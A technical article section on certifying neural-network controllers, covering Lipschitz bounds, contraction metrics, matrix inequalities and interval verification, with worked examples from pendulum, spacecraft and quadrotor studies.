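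A local constant applies only while the readings stay in the range it was computed for. If sensor errors never exceed v̄, the analyst can widen the range of states by v̄ and compute the constant over the wider range. Gaussian errors have no such limit, so the analyst must either use the global constant or add an allowance for the probability that a reading leaves the range.

### Exact and sampled constants

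A ReLU network is linear wherever the same set of units is on. Its exact Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among the sets that occur. In the example, three of the four possible sets occur, with slopes 0, −4 and 0. A network with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ sets, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take exponential time. Some methods use mixed-integer programming, with one on-off variable per unit. Others use branch and bound, which repeatedly splits the range of inputs and discards pieces that cannot contain the steepest slope. If the analyst stops branch and bound early, the largest upper bound among the remaining pieces is still a valid upper bound on the constant.

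It is much easier to compute the network's slope at many sample readings and take the largest, but this gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, however many samples one takes. In the example, the steep part of the policy covers a tenth of the range from −10 to 10. Ten readings drawn at random from that range have a 35 per cent chance of all missing it, and the estimate is then 0. Sampling is still useful for judging an upper bound, because a bound close to a sampled slope can't be very loose.

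| Method | Result for the two-unit policy | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 32.5 | Upper bound for all readings |
| Product after rescaling | 8 | Upper bound for all readings |
| LipSDP | 4 | Upper bound for all readings |
| Intervals, readings from 2 to 3 | 0 | Upper bound for that range |
| Enumeration of active units | 4 | Exact value |
| Sampled slopes | Between 0 and 4 | Lower bound only |

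### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Semidefinite methods require too much computation to be practical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, according to Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. Linear bound propagation handles millions of neurons, but its bounds are often loose for errors bounded in Euclidean norm. One reason is that it encloses a ball of possible values in a box whose corners, in n dimensions, are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

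Chiu and colleagues combine the two approaches by using semidefinite constraints to tighten the linear bounds. On five image classifiers trained without any limit on their Lipschitz constants, their method improved verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 per cent over the best earlier methods. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that a method proves the network will classify correctly despite small perturbations. The method bounds the network's outputs rather than its slopes. This is enough for the added-disturbance split, which needs only a limit on how far an error of size v̄ can move the command.

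Verification that continues until the bound is nearly exact is still practical only for much smaller networks. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) analysed a controller with two hidden layers of 32 tanh units for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. The task was to enclose all the states the quadrotor could reach in ten steps, or one second, from a box of initial states.

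The method bounds the network's output using its slope and curvature at the centre of each piece, along with a limit on how fast the curvature changes. With a tolerance of 0.01, it needed about 120,000 pieces and 109 seconds, whereas an earlier method that used only the slope at the centre needed 908,000 pieces and 320 seconds. At a tolerance of 0.001, the new method still needed far fewer pieces but took almost as long as the earlier one (531 and 555 seconds).

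Policies that choose whole sequences of actions from camera images are far larger. A diffusion policy starts with a random action sequence and repeatedly uses a network to remove noise from it, guided by the robot's observation. *STEP* (Li, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports theoretical and sampled Lipschitz constants for such networks on several robot tasks. For pushing a T-shaped block, with the state as input, the theoretical value was about 950 and the largest sampled value was 54.9. For hanging a tool, with images as input, the values were about 120 million and 362, respectively.

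Neither number is a proven upper bound. The theoretical value multiplies the largest layer norm from each of four parts of the network and omits the other layers, whose norms may also exceed 1. The sampled value is a lower bound. Both measure sensitivity to the action sequence the network is refining, whereas L_π measures sensitivity to the observation. The figures suggest how loose a product of norms can be for a large policy, but an analyst can't use either to bound the effect of sensor noise.

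### Why a Lipschitz constant alone is not enough

A Lipschitz constant does not depend on the sign of the slope, so even an exact value of L_π does not determine whether the policy pushes the state back toward equilibrium or away from it. The policy +4 tanh(y) has the same constant as the one-neuron policy, but in the loop dx/dt = x + u it makes small deviations grow at rate 5.

An analyst who knows only that the uncontrolled system has slope 1 and that L_π is 4 has to allow for such a policy. The deviation r then satisfies dr/dt ≤ 5r + 4v̄, which gives

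r(t) ≤ (4v̄/5)(e^(5t) − 1).

For v̄ = 0.1, the exponential bound is 11.8 after one unit of time and about 1,760 after two, whereas contraction gave a bound of 0.32 for all time. The exponential bound cannot be tightened without more information, because the policy +4 tanh(y) reaches it as long as the noise and the state are small.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CMR*, obtain a bound of the same kind for humanoid robots that walk with noisy sensors. They consider the return, the total reward that a policy earns over H steps. The observation error is at most δ_max, the policy's slope is at most M, and L_f and L_r are the Lipschitz constants of the robot's dynamics and of the reward. The loss of return compared with the optimal policy is then at most a constant times

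H L_r L_f^H M δ_max.

The bound is proportional to M, so a less sensitive policy lowers it, but the factor L_f^H usually matters far more. If L_f is 1.01, this factor is about 21,000 after a thousand steps.

Zeng and colleagues remove the exponential by assuming contraction. They map the robot's state to an internal representation in which the distance between two runs shrinks by a factor κ < 1 at each step, apart from an error due to differences in the actions. The loss of return is then at most a constant times η/(1 − κ), where η is an upper bound on the average difference between the policy's actions and the optimal ones. This bound doesn't depend on H, but observation noise affects it only through η. Training penalises pairs of states that violate the contraction assumption, but nobody has verified that it holds throughout the robot's operating range.

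The analysis of diffusion policies by Li and colleagues shows how a Lipschitz constant can defeat an attempt to prove contraction. Each refinement step divides the action sequence by √α, where α is between 0 and 1, and subtracts b times the network's output, with b > 0. Their proof that the step contracts assumes

1/√α + bL < 1,

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The first term already exceeds 1, so no network satisfies the assumption. A step can contract only if the network's output changes in the same direction as its input, so that the subtraction offsets the expansion. The constant L discards that direction. The contraction factors that they measured, between 0.63 and 0.90, suggest that the steps do contract near the sequences they tested, but the theorem does not establish it.

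### Using the slopes inside the loop

Combining L_π with a contraction rate also loosens the bound, even when both are exact. For the one-neuron controller, the limit of 0.32 used the noise gain of 4, which occurs at x = 0, and the contraction rate of 1.24, which occurs at |x| = 0.8, but no state has both. Noise has a strong effect where the policy is steep, but the loop also contracts quickly there, and both effects weaken as the policy flattens.

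To use this link, let z be the gap between the noisy and noise-free runs. Their readings differ by z + v, so the difference in tanh is s(z + v) for some s between the smallest and largest slopes in the range. The gap therefore obeys

dz/dt = z − 4s(z + v).

The gap |z| shrinks whenever it exceeds 4s/(4s − 1) times the error |v|. If the runs stay within |x| ≤ 0.8 and the errors within 0.1, then s is at least 0.487, and the gap never exceeds 2.05 × 0.1 = 0.21. Repeating the calculation on the smaller region that the runs then occupy lowers this limit to 0.15. The earlier method gave a limit of 0.18, and a constant offset produces a gap of 0.133.

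For a whole network, the slope conditions on the neurons play the part of s. An incremental quadratic constraint is an inequality, quadratic in the differences between two runs, that a component of the loop always satisfies. The condition qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0 is one example. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version for slopes between any two limits k₁ and k₂, which amounts to

(qᵢ − k₁pᵢ)(k₂pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

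Suppose that a digital controller steers a linear system and reads the state with error v. Let z⁺ be the gap one step later. The analyst looks for a positive definite matrix P, a number γ and non-negative multipliers λᵢ such that

z⁺ᵀPz⁺ − zᵀPz + ‖z‖² − γ‖v‖² + Σ λᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0

for all values of z, v and the qᵢ. Since z⁺ and the pᵢ depend linearly on these values, this is a matrix inequality, and it is linear in the unknowns P, γ and λᵢ. A semidefinite solver can therefore search for a solution.

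For the real network, the sum over neurons is never negative. Without noise, zᵀPz therefore falls by at least ‖z‖² at every step, so the loop contracts in the constant metric P. With noise, adding the inequality over all steps gives

Σ‖z‖² ≤ γ Σ‖v‖² + z₀ᵀPz₀,

where z₀ is the initial gap. Over a long run, the RMS deviation is at most √γ times the RMS sensor error. The number √γ is a bound on the incremental ℓ₂ gain, and one solution thus gives both contraction and a limit on the effect of noise.

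This gain limits an average over time, so a single deviation can be larger. If the errors never exceed v̄ and both runs start from the same state, the same inequality limits every deviation to √γ × √(p̄/p̲) × v̄, where p̄ and p̲ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. In the one-neuron loop, the continuous-time version of the inequality has a solution with √γ = 2.05, the same factor as in the direct calculation.

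If slopes may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the inequality must also hold when every qᵢ is zero, as if all the neurons were saturated, so the rest of the loop has to contract without the network. In the running example, the uncontrolled state grows exponentially, so no solution exists with these global slopes. This is correct, since large states do diverge. The solution with √γ = 2.05 relied on slopes of at least 0.487, a bound that holds only in a limited region.

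### The 2026 analyses of whole loops

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, apply this approach to a broader class of policies. In an implicit network, the vector of hidden values η solves an equation in which η appears on both sides:

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vη + d.

Here φ is the activation function, and b and d are biases. An ordinary layered network is the special case in which each hidden value depends only on earlier ones. If hidden values depend on each other in a loop, the equation may have several solutions or none. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that it has exactly one if the largest eigenvalue of |W| is below 1, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Under the same condition, |K| + |V|(I − |W|)⁻¹|U| is a Lipschitz bound on the policy.

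The certified example is a policy with two hidden units that controls the unstable system x⁺ = 1.2x + u. Its activation is a leaky ReLU, with slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.5 for negative ones. Because the slope is never zero, the system's instability does not rule out a certificate. The policy is exactly u = −1.217y, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.217, but the Lipschitz formula gives a bound of 2.8.

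The matrix inequality in this example bounds the sum of x² + 0.05u² over time, with later steps weighted slightly less. The certified bound on this cost is 1.3006 times the square of the initial state, and the exact cost is 1.0744 times. The same certificate implies that the gap between two runs is multiplied by at most 0.486 at each step. The actual factor is 0.017. Most of the difference between these two factors arises because the inequality allows both units to have slope 0.5 at once, which would make the factor 0.46. In the real policy, one unit always has slope 1 while the other has slope 0.5.

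Calafiore and El Ghaoui leave disturbances to future work, so their inequality has no sensor-noise term and gives no √γ. Combining the Lipschitz bound with the contraction factor still limits the lasting deviation to 2.8v̄/(1 − 0.486), or about 5.4v̄, for errors of at most v̄. The true worst case is 1.24v̄. Calafiore and El Ghaoui also warn that their global slope limits can be very conservative for unstable systems with limited actuators, which need regional checks instead.

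Wang and colleagues include an external signal that can enter the state, the policy's input or both, so their theorem covers sensor noise. It also allows for uncertain components, such as an actuator that delivers slightly more or less force than commanded. The full matrix inequality includes every neuron. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the computation worked for a network with 60 layers of 50 neurons but ran out of memory at 80 layers.

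The alternative that needs the least computation is a small-gain test, which replaces the network with its Lipschitz bound. This discards the direction of the network's response, so the rest of the loop has to contract strongly enough to tolerate a response of that size in any direction. Wang and colleagues propose a reduced inequality that lies between the two. They first run a fast Lipschitz method on all layers except the last. They then combine the result with the last layer and the rest of the loop in a smaller matrix inequality, whose size doesn't depend on the network's depth. If this inequality has no solution, the algorithm adjusts how the Lipschitz step weights different input directions and tries again.

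The table gives the best bound on the incremental ℓ₂ gain that they found with each approach.

| System and network | Full inequality | Reduced inequality | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, 60 layers of 50 neurons | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| Five states, 60 layers of 50 neurons | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| One state, 5,000 layers of 50 neurons | Out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five states, 5,000 layers of 50 neurons | Out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
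| Spacecraft docking, two hidden layers of 256 neurons | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

The docking example is the closest to a real controller. A linear controller steers one spacecraft towards another, a tanh network adds a correction, and each thruster's force may be wrong by up to 5 per cent. The linear controller already stabilises the system, so saturated neurons are not an obstacle. The full inequality is still practical to solve for a network of this size, and the small-gain bound is 56 per cent larger than the bound it gives. The reduced inequality matters more for deep networks, although few controllers have close to 5,000 layers.

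None of these gains describes sensor noise, because the network reads the exact state in every example. In the docking example, the disturbance is an error in the thrust. To get a noise gain for the docking controller, the analyst would have to add the sensor error to the inputs of both the network and the linear controller and solve the inequality again. If the algorithm finds no solution, it returns "unknown", which does not mean the loop is unstable.

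Both analyses assume that the system is linear apart from the network and any bounded uncertainty. An analyst can treat a mild nonlinearity as another component with limited slope. For a strongly nonlinear system, a constant metric may not exist, and the analyst then has to find a metric that varies with the state and check it region by region.

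## Verifying that the closed loop contracts

For a nonlinear system steered by a trained policy, contraction in a metric M is a separate matrix inequality at every state of the region:

C(x) = Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM + 2cM ⪯ 0,

where J is the closed-loop Jacobian. The policy enters twice. Its slope is part of J, and its command helps determine where the state moves next, which sets the rate Ṁ at which the metric changes along the way. The analyst also needs limits on the eigenvalues of M. If M is itself a neural network, the usual way to get a lower limit is to let the network output a matrix N(x) and to set M = NᵀN + aI, whose eigenvalues are never below a. The inequality describes the loop without sensor noise, which is all that the added-disturbance split requires.

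For a simple system, the check can be done by hand. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses the example dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁², with both states between −2 and 2. With the constant metric M = diag(12, 1) and c = 0.4, the matrix C has −14.4 and −1.2 on its diagonal and 2x₁ off it. C is negative definite when 4x₁² < 14.4 × 1.2, or |x₁| < 2.08, so the condition holds throughout this region. With the Euclidean metric, M = I, both diagonal entries are −1.2 and the condition holds only for |x₁| < 0.6. With a trained network in the loop, the entries of C are complicated functions of all the states, and bounding them requires a computer.

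### Checking sampled states

The easiest test is to compute the largest eigenvalue of C at many states and look for positive values. This can find violations but can't rule them out. Suppose we add a second neuron, 0.02 tanh(200(y − 0.35)), to the one-neuron policy −4 tanh(y). The command changes by at most 0.02, but at y = 0.35 the slope rises by 4, and small gaps between runs there grow at rate 1.45. Sampling at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on misses this, because at 0.3 and 0.4 the second neuron adds less than a ten-millionth to the slope.

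A Lipschitz constant extends a check at sampled states to the whole region. Let h(x) be the largest eigenvalue of C(x), L a Lipschitz constant of h, and τ the greatest distance from any state in the region to the nearest sample. If h is at most −Lτ at every sample, it is at most zero throughout the region. For the original one-neuron loop, the same reasoning applies directly to the slope J = 1 − 4 sech²(x), which changes by at most 3.08 per unit of x. At x = −0.4 and x = 0.4, J is −2.42. No state in |x| ≤ 0.8 is more than 0.4 from one of these points, so J is at most −2.42 + 3.08 × 0.4 = −1.19 throughout. Two samples are therefore enough to prove a contraction rate of 1.19; the true rate is 1.24. With the second neuron added, the constant rises from 3.08 to about 619, and J would have to be below −31 at samples spaced 0.1 apart, so the test correctly does not certify the loop.

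Sun, Jha and Fan (2020), in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, introduced this test for a policy and a metric that are both neural networks. They derive a Lipschitz constant for h from those of its parts. Write A for the Jacobian of the system with the command held fixed, B for the input matrix and K for the policy's slope. With L for the Lipschitz constant of each part and S for its largest norm, h has the Lipschitz constant

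L_Ṁ + 2(S_M L_A + S_A L_M + S_M S_B L_K + S_B S_K L_M + S_M S_K L_B + cL_M).

The constant L_K limits how fast the policy's slope changes, whereas L_π limits the slope itself. A ReLU policy has a finite L_π, but its slope jumps, so it has no finite L_K and the test does not apply.

Sun and colleagues also misstate the rule by taking τ to be the distance between neighbouring grid points. In n dimensions, the centre of a grid cell of width w is w√n/2 from the nearest grid point. This distance exceeds w when n is 5 or more, so the published rule then leaves the centres of the cells unchecked.

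The number of grid points limits this method. For a box that extends a distance B from its centre in each direction, Preciado shows that 1 + B√n·L/s points per axis are enough, where −s is the largest value of h in the box. In the two-state system above, the median ratio s/L over 19 learned metrics was about 0.0057, which for B = 2 gives 497 points per axis, or about 250,000 in all. If the ratio stayed the same for ten states, the formula would give 1,111 points per axis and 3 × 10³⁰ in all, which would take about 90 trillion years to check at a billion points per second. A controller that tracks a moving reference needs even more points, because the inequality of Sun and colleagues must hold for every combination of state, reference state and reference command. With ten states and four commands, the grid has 24 dimensions.

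*Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (Basu, Dey and Jagtap, 2025) applies samples with a margin to a system with unknown equations. Basu and colleagues train a function V of two states that must lie between two increasing functions of the gap between them and decrease at each step, apart from a term for the difference in inputs. That term would suit sensor noise, which is also an input to the loop. But no V can satisfy their margin. When a pair consists of the same sample twice, the gap is zero, and V would have to be at least a positive margin and at most minus that margin. Leaving out pairs closer than some chosen distance would repair the test, but it would then prove only that gaps shrink to roughly that distance. The matrix inequality doesn't have this problem, because differentiation divides out the size of the gap.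 The method also needs Lipschitz constants for the unknown system, which Basu and colleagues estimate from data, so the proof would depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

### Solvers for logical formulas

A solver can instead search for a violation. To prove a rate of 1.2 in the one-neuron loop, the analyst gives a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver the formula "|x| ≤ 0.8 and 1 − 4 sech²(x) > −1.2". An SMT solver for formulas over the real numbers either proves that no x satisfies the formula or returns a point that satisfies it to within a set tolerance. This method needs no Lipschitz constant, and it gives a false alarm only when the returned point satisfies the formula within the tolerance but not exactly.

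With several states, the formula has to express that a matrix has no positive eigenvalue, usually through the signs of determinants. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) counts 2ⁿ − 1 determinants for n states, which is 1,023 for ten. A strict inequality needs only n of them, but the largest is the determinant of the whole matrix, and every entry contains the policy and metric networks. Sun and colleagues found that SMT solvers could not handle the networks in their experiments. Fitzsimmons and Liu verified neural metrics with an SMT solver in 2024, but for systems without a neural controller.

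### Interval bounds and partitions

Interval arithmetic covers a whole box of states in one calculation, so it does not need a grid of points, but it loses some accuracy. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) uses it to build a contraction test for smooth policies and metrics. The test assumes that the command enters the system linearly through a constant input matrix, and that interval bounds on the uncontrolled dynamics and their Jacobian are available.

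For each box, the method runs both networks through the same layer-by-layer interval calculation that bounds a policy's slope over a range of readings. This gives an interval for each entry of the policy's Jacobian and of the metric's derivatives. Interval sums and products then give lower and upper bounds on every entry of C(x) that hold throughout the box.

The remaining task is to show that no matrix within those limits has a positive eigenvalue. Davydov builds a single matrix G for this purpose. Its diagonal entries are the upper limits from C, and each off-diagonal entry is the largest absolute value that the limits allow. For any vector v,

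vᵀC(x)v ≤ |v|ᵀG|v|,

where |v| contains the absolute values of the entries of v. If G has no positive eigenvalue, the right side is never positive, and the inequality holds in the whole box. If G fails the test, the algorithm can cut the box in half along every axis and try each of the 2ⁿ pieces, because intervals are tighter on smaller boxes.

Smaller boxes do not remove every source of excess. For example, the constant 3 × 3 matrix C with −1.1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else has eigenvalues −3.1, −0.1 and −0.1, so it meets the condition. In G the off-diagonal entries become +1 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.9, so this comparison fails on any box, however small. The problem does not arise with two states, because changing the sign of the off-diagonal entry of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix does not change its eigenvalues.

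Davydov's experiment uses an inverted pendulum with two states, angle and speed. The policy network has two hidden layers of 16 units each, and the metric network has two of 32. Training began with 256 boxes on a small region around the upright position and enlarged the region whenever all the boxes passed. After 20,000 epochs, the certificate covered angles up to 160 degrees from upright and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. A scaled tanh at the policy's output kept the torque within four times the pendulum's maximum gravitational torque, so the certificate accounts for that limit.

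An analyst needs a positive contraction rate c before using this result in a noise bound. Davydov sets c = 0 to simplify the derivation. With c = 0, the inequality proves only that gaps between trajectories do not grow in the metric, and the deviation bound ℓv̄/c is infinite. A positive rate follows if the eigenvalues are strictly negative in every box, or if the analyst includes a positive c in the test from the start.

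### The asymmetric matrix and its corners

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov tightened two steps of this calculation in March 2026, and their method, in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, reached ten states. Their metric is M = ΘᵀΘ + aI, where a network outputs the upper triangular matrix Θ(x). They replace C by the matrix

G = a(J + cI) + Θᵀ[Θ̇ + Θ(J + cI)],

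where Θ̇ is the rate of change of Θ along the run. This G has nothing to do with Davydov's comparison matrix, and it is generally not symmetric. Multiplying out the terms confirms that G + Gᵀ = C. The contraction condition therefore holds exactly when the logarithmic norm μ(G), the largest eigenvalue of (G + Gᵀ)/2, is at most zero.

At a single state the two forms are equivalent, but over a box they can give different bounds. Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as if it were a separate variable. The paper shows the effect with one state and a = 0, for which

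C = Θ²J + JΘ² + ΘΘ̇ + Θ̇Θ + 2cΘ² and 2G = 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)).

Let Θ lie between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. In the formula for C, the two terms with J add up to between −2 and 2, the two terms with Θ̇ add up to between −4 and −1.5, and the last term, which contains c, is between 0.25 and 1. The sum runs from −5.75 to 1.5, so the test fails. But C can't reach 1.5, because Θ would have to be 1 in the terms with J and c and 0.5 in the terms with Θ̇.

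In the formula for G, J + c lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and so does its product with Θ. Adding Θ̇ gives a range from −2.5 to 0. Multiplying by Θ leaves that range unchanged, so 2G lies between −5 and 0 and the test succeeds. In this example the range is also exact. The bound improves because the negative Θ̇ offsets the positive ΘJ before we multiply by the uncertain Θ.

With n states, G has n² entries, each with a lower and an upper limit. The largest value of μ occurs when every entry is at one of its two limits, but there are 2^(n²) such combinations, or about 10³⁰ for ten states. A theorem that Jiri Rohn published in 1994 reduces the number to 2ⁿ. Let Gᶜ contain the midpoints of the intervals and G^Δ their half-widths. The largest μ is the maximum of

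μ(Gᶜ + diag(s) G^Δ diag(s))

over all vectors s whose entries are +1 or −1.

This is because, for any vector v and any matrix G within the limits, vᵀGv is at most vᵀGᶜv + |v|ᵀG^Δ|v|. If s contains the signs of the entries of v, then |v| = diag(s)v, and the bound becomes vᵀ(Gᶜ + diag(s) G^Δ diag(s))v. So for every v, one of the 2ⁿ matrices gives a value at least as large as G does. All of these matrices also lie within the limits, so the test is no more conservative than the intervals themselves. In each matrix, the diagonal entries are at their upper limits, and an off-diagonal entry is at its upper limit if its two signs agree and at its lower limit if they differ. Reversing all the signs in s gives the same matrix, so half of the 1,024 checks for ten states are duplicates.

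The 3 × 3 matrix that the earlier comparison could not certify passes this test, because a matrix with no uncertainty has only itself as a corner. The number of eigenvalue calculations doubles with each additional state. A graphics processor can easily run a thousand in parallel, but 30 states would require half a billion distinct calculations for each box.

Linear bound propagation gives the intervals for G, and the whole calculation is differentiable. Training can therefore minimise the amount by which the verifier's bounds on μ(G) and on the largest eigenvalue of M exceed their targets. When this loss reaches zero, the networks are certified.

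### The ten-state quadrotor

The test case is a quadrotor whose ten states are three position coordinates, three velocities, thrust and three angles. The policy and the metric network each have two hidden layers of 32 units. The region allows positions within 10 units of the origin along each axis, velocities up to 5, thrust within a third of its hovering value, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, and yaw up to 90 degrees. Splitting the region into 100 boxes along roll and pitch was enough, with the other eight states left whole. At the end of training the loop had a certified contraction rate of 0.1, in a metric with eigenvalues between 1 and 50. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including 62 seconds to compile the program.

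Because the certificate does not prove that the quadrotor stays in the region, the tracking guarantee needs a tube of radius R around the reference trajectory that fits inside the region. With the paper's simplest conversion to ordinary distance, the guarantee covers starting states within R√(1/50), or about 0.14R, of the reference. Even for hovering at the centre of the region, R is at most 0.39, because roll and pitch may not exceed 0.39 radians. The guaranteed starting distance is therefore at most about 0.055, in a region 20 units wide in each position coordinate. Measuring distance in the metric itself could give a larger set of starting states, but finding it requires searching for shortest paths.

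The paper includes 100 simulated runs in which the controller tracked a knot-shaped path from random starting states in the verified region. Some runs left the region, and the controller brought them back and onto the path. These runs suggest that the guarantee is conservative, though they don't extend it.

The method also leaves out limits on the commands. If a motor can't deliver the commanded force, the real loop has a different Jacobian. Suppose the actuator in the one-neuron loop can produce a force of at most 2. When |x| is above 0.55, the command exceeds this limit, and a change in the reading no longer changes the force. The slope of the loop is then +1, so gaps grow for 0.55 < |x| ≤ 0.8, where the certificate for the unlimited policy gives a contraction rate of 1.24. Building the limit into the policy before verification, as Davydov did for the pendulum, avoids this error. The quadrotor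 paper leaves both bounded commands and a proof that runs stay in the region to future work.

### Policies with kinks

All of these tests except plain sampling and SMT search rely on smooth changes in the slope or on bounds for the metric's derivative, and the matrix inequality itself needs a Jacobian. A ReLU policy has none at its kinks. The condition of Li and colleagues compares pairs of nearby states instead. For a digital loop with update x⁺ = F(x), it requires that

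(F(x) − F(y))ᵀ M(F(x)) (F(x) − F(y)) ≤ ρ² (x − y)ᵀ M(x) (x − y)

for some ρ < 1, every x in the region and every y in the region within a small distance ε of x. The update F only has to be continuous.

Suppose the running example uses a kinked policy, u = −4y for positive readings and u = −2y for negative ones, with the control updated every 0.05 units of time. Each update multiplies a positive state by 0.85 and a negative one by 0.95. The update has no derivative at zero, but it still multiplies the distance between any two states by at most 0.95, even when they are on opposite sides of zero. To prove contraction over longer distances, we cut the path between two states into short pieces. Each piece shrinks by the factor ρ at every step, so the whole path does too, apart from an arbitrarily small loss from smoothing the path in the proof.

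This theorem requires an invariant region, which is a region that no run leaves. Li and colleagues find it with a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that falls at every step. If it falls everywhere inside one of its level sets, a run that starts inside that set can't leave it. They prove both this property and the pair condition with α,β-CROWN, a program that combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. For the pair condition, the search covers both x and the difference y − x, so it has twice as many dimensions as the state. The inequality also has little slack when x and y are very close, because both sides approach zero.

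The main example is again an inverted pendulum, simulated in steps of 0.05. The controller and its Lyapunov function came from a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues on stable neural control. Using a learned metric, Li and colleagues certified contraction on 88.6 per cent of the area already shown to be safe with the Lyapunov function. Verification took 5.8 hours, far longer than the training run for the ten-state quadrotor. However, the quadrotor's policy was trained to satisfy its verifier, whereas Li and colleagues took the pendulum's policy as it was, which is also the situation of an analyst who receives a finished network.

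Li and colleagues advise against strong regularisation of the metric network, because it pushes the metric towards Euclidean distance, in which contraction is much harder to prove. This is good advice when the goal is only to prove convergence. But a bound on the deviation under noise scales with the square root of the metric's condition number, so a metric free to vary widely may give a bound too large to be useful.

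### Learning from failed checks

In Preciado's method, published in November 2026, a learner proposes a metric and a verifier tries to prove the inequality over the region. If the proof fails, the verifier returns the points where it failed, and the learner adds them to its training data and tries again. The method is called "neurosymbolic" because it combines a neural metric with an explicit mathematical condition. The verifier rounds every bound in the unfavourable direction, so floating-point errors can't produce a false certificate.

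The experiments distinguish two reasons why verification can fail. The metric may be wrong, or it may be right but too close to the limit for the verifier to prove it. On the two-state system from the start of this section, with polynomial metrics and a grid of 121 × 121 points, training with a fixed margin stalled in 19 of 20 runs. The learner had met its training target, so it stopped changing the metric, but the verifier required a larger margin. Raising the target along with the required margin did worse, and none of the 20 runs succeeded. The metrics varied more and more steeply, and the Lipschitz constant grew by a factor of up to ten million. On a grid of 2,001 × 2,001 points, 19 of 20 runs with the rising target produced a certificate, as did all 20 with a fixed margin, so the finer grid made the difference.

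Using boxes of different sizes takes less computation than a uniform grid, because the verifier subdivides only where the margin is small. For one of the learned metrics, the grid check took 3.2 seconds and an adaptive check with 121 boxes took 0.12 seconds. The amount of computation still depends on the dimension. In a three-state example, 11 of 20 runs succeeded, with a median of about 10,000 boxes, and the other nine reached the limit of 12,000.

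Preciado also tested neural metrics with six tanh units on a model of two connected power generators. For angle and speed differences of up to 0.25, all 20 runs gave a certificate at a rate of 0.05. At 0.5 none did, although two of the metrics were certified with eight times as many boxes, and at 0.75 none succeeded. A single constant matrix, found by hand after the experiment, also certifies the smallest region, just as diag(12, 1) certifies the two-state system. Li and colleagues studied a discretised version of the same generator model, where a constant metric covered 31 per cent of the invariant region and a neural one covered all of it in 62 seconds. It makes sense to try a constant metric first, since it is easy to check and adds no derivative terms to the noise bounds, and to train a network only if the region it certifies is too small.

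A proof with slack gives more than the requested rate. If C has no eigenvalue above −η and the metric none above m̄, the loop contracts at the higher rate c + η/(2m̄). The slack can also pay for errors in the model. Suppose that the true rate of change differs from the model's by at most δ₀, and its Jacobian by at most δ₁. The certificate remains valid for the true system if

η > m₁δ₀ + 2m̄δ₁,

where m₁ limits how fast the metric varies with the state. For one polynomial metric with η = 0.0386, this allowed errors of only about 0.003 in each. The condition still held at all sampled states when the error was four times as large.

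None of these experiments includes a controller. A loop with a fixed, smooth policy is a system of the same type, so the theory covers it, but how much computation a realistic policy would require is unknown.

### Showing that runs stay inside

A contraction certificate on a box needs a separate argument that runs stay in the box. Preciado's two-state system contracts on its box, yet a run that starts at the corner (2, 2) leaves at once, with x₂ increasing at a rate of 2. Preciado's bound on the distance between two runs multiplies the length of a curve between their starting points by √(m̄/m̲)e^(−ct), and it holds only while every run that starts on the curve stays in the region. A convex invariant set guarantees this. In the generator model, such a set can be defined using physical energy. Friction makes the energy fall, so a run that starts inside the box below a certain energy level never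 leaves.

For a run of limited length, the analyst can instead compute the possible states at each step. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) encloses each step's states in a box, using linear bounds on the policy and the dynamics together and splitting where the bounds are too loose. If the initial states form a convex set and all the later boxes lie inside the contraction region, then both runs and every run between them stay inside for that many steps. The analyst can include the effect of sensor errors in the bounded disturbance that the model allows at each step.

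Akinwande and colleagues tested their program on 12 standard problems with neural controllers. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold, and computed the possible states for the four problems whose specification is false. One of these four, a 12-state aircraft, took 14.6 seconds for 20 steps. The program failed on a 12-state quadrotor over 50 steps, as did every competing program that could attempt it. Contraction certificates now exist for a ten-state quadrotor, but it may not yet be possible to prove that a quadrotor stays in the region where its certificate applies.

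### The methods compared

The table lists the largest or most relevant example that each method has certified. The times are not directly comparable because some include training and the computers differ.

| Work and check | States | Networks | Time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preciado, grid with Lipschitz margin | 2 | Metric: 6 units; no policy | 11 s per round of checking | Smooth dynamics |
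| Preciado, adaptive boxes | 3 | Polynomial metric; no policy | About 10,000 boxes | Polynomial dynamics |
| Davydov, intervals and one eigenvalue test per box | 2 | Policy: 2 × 16 units; metric: 2 × 32 | 20,000 training epochs | Smooth networks, constant input matrix |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues, linear bounds and 2ⁿ corners | 10 | Policy and metric: 2 × 32 units each | 644 s with training | Smooth dynamics and networks |
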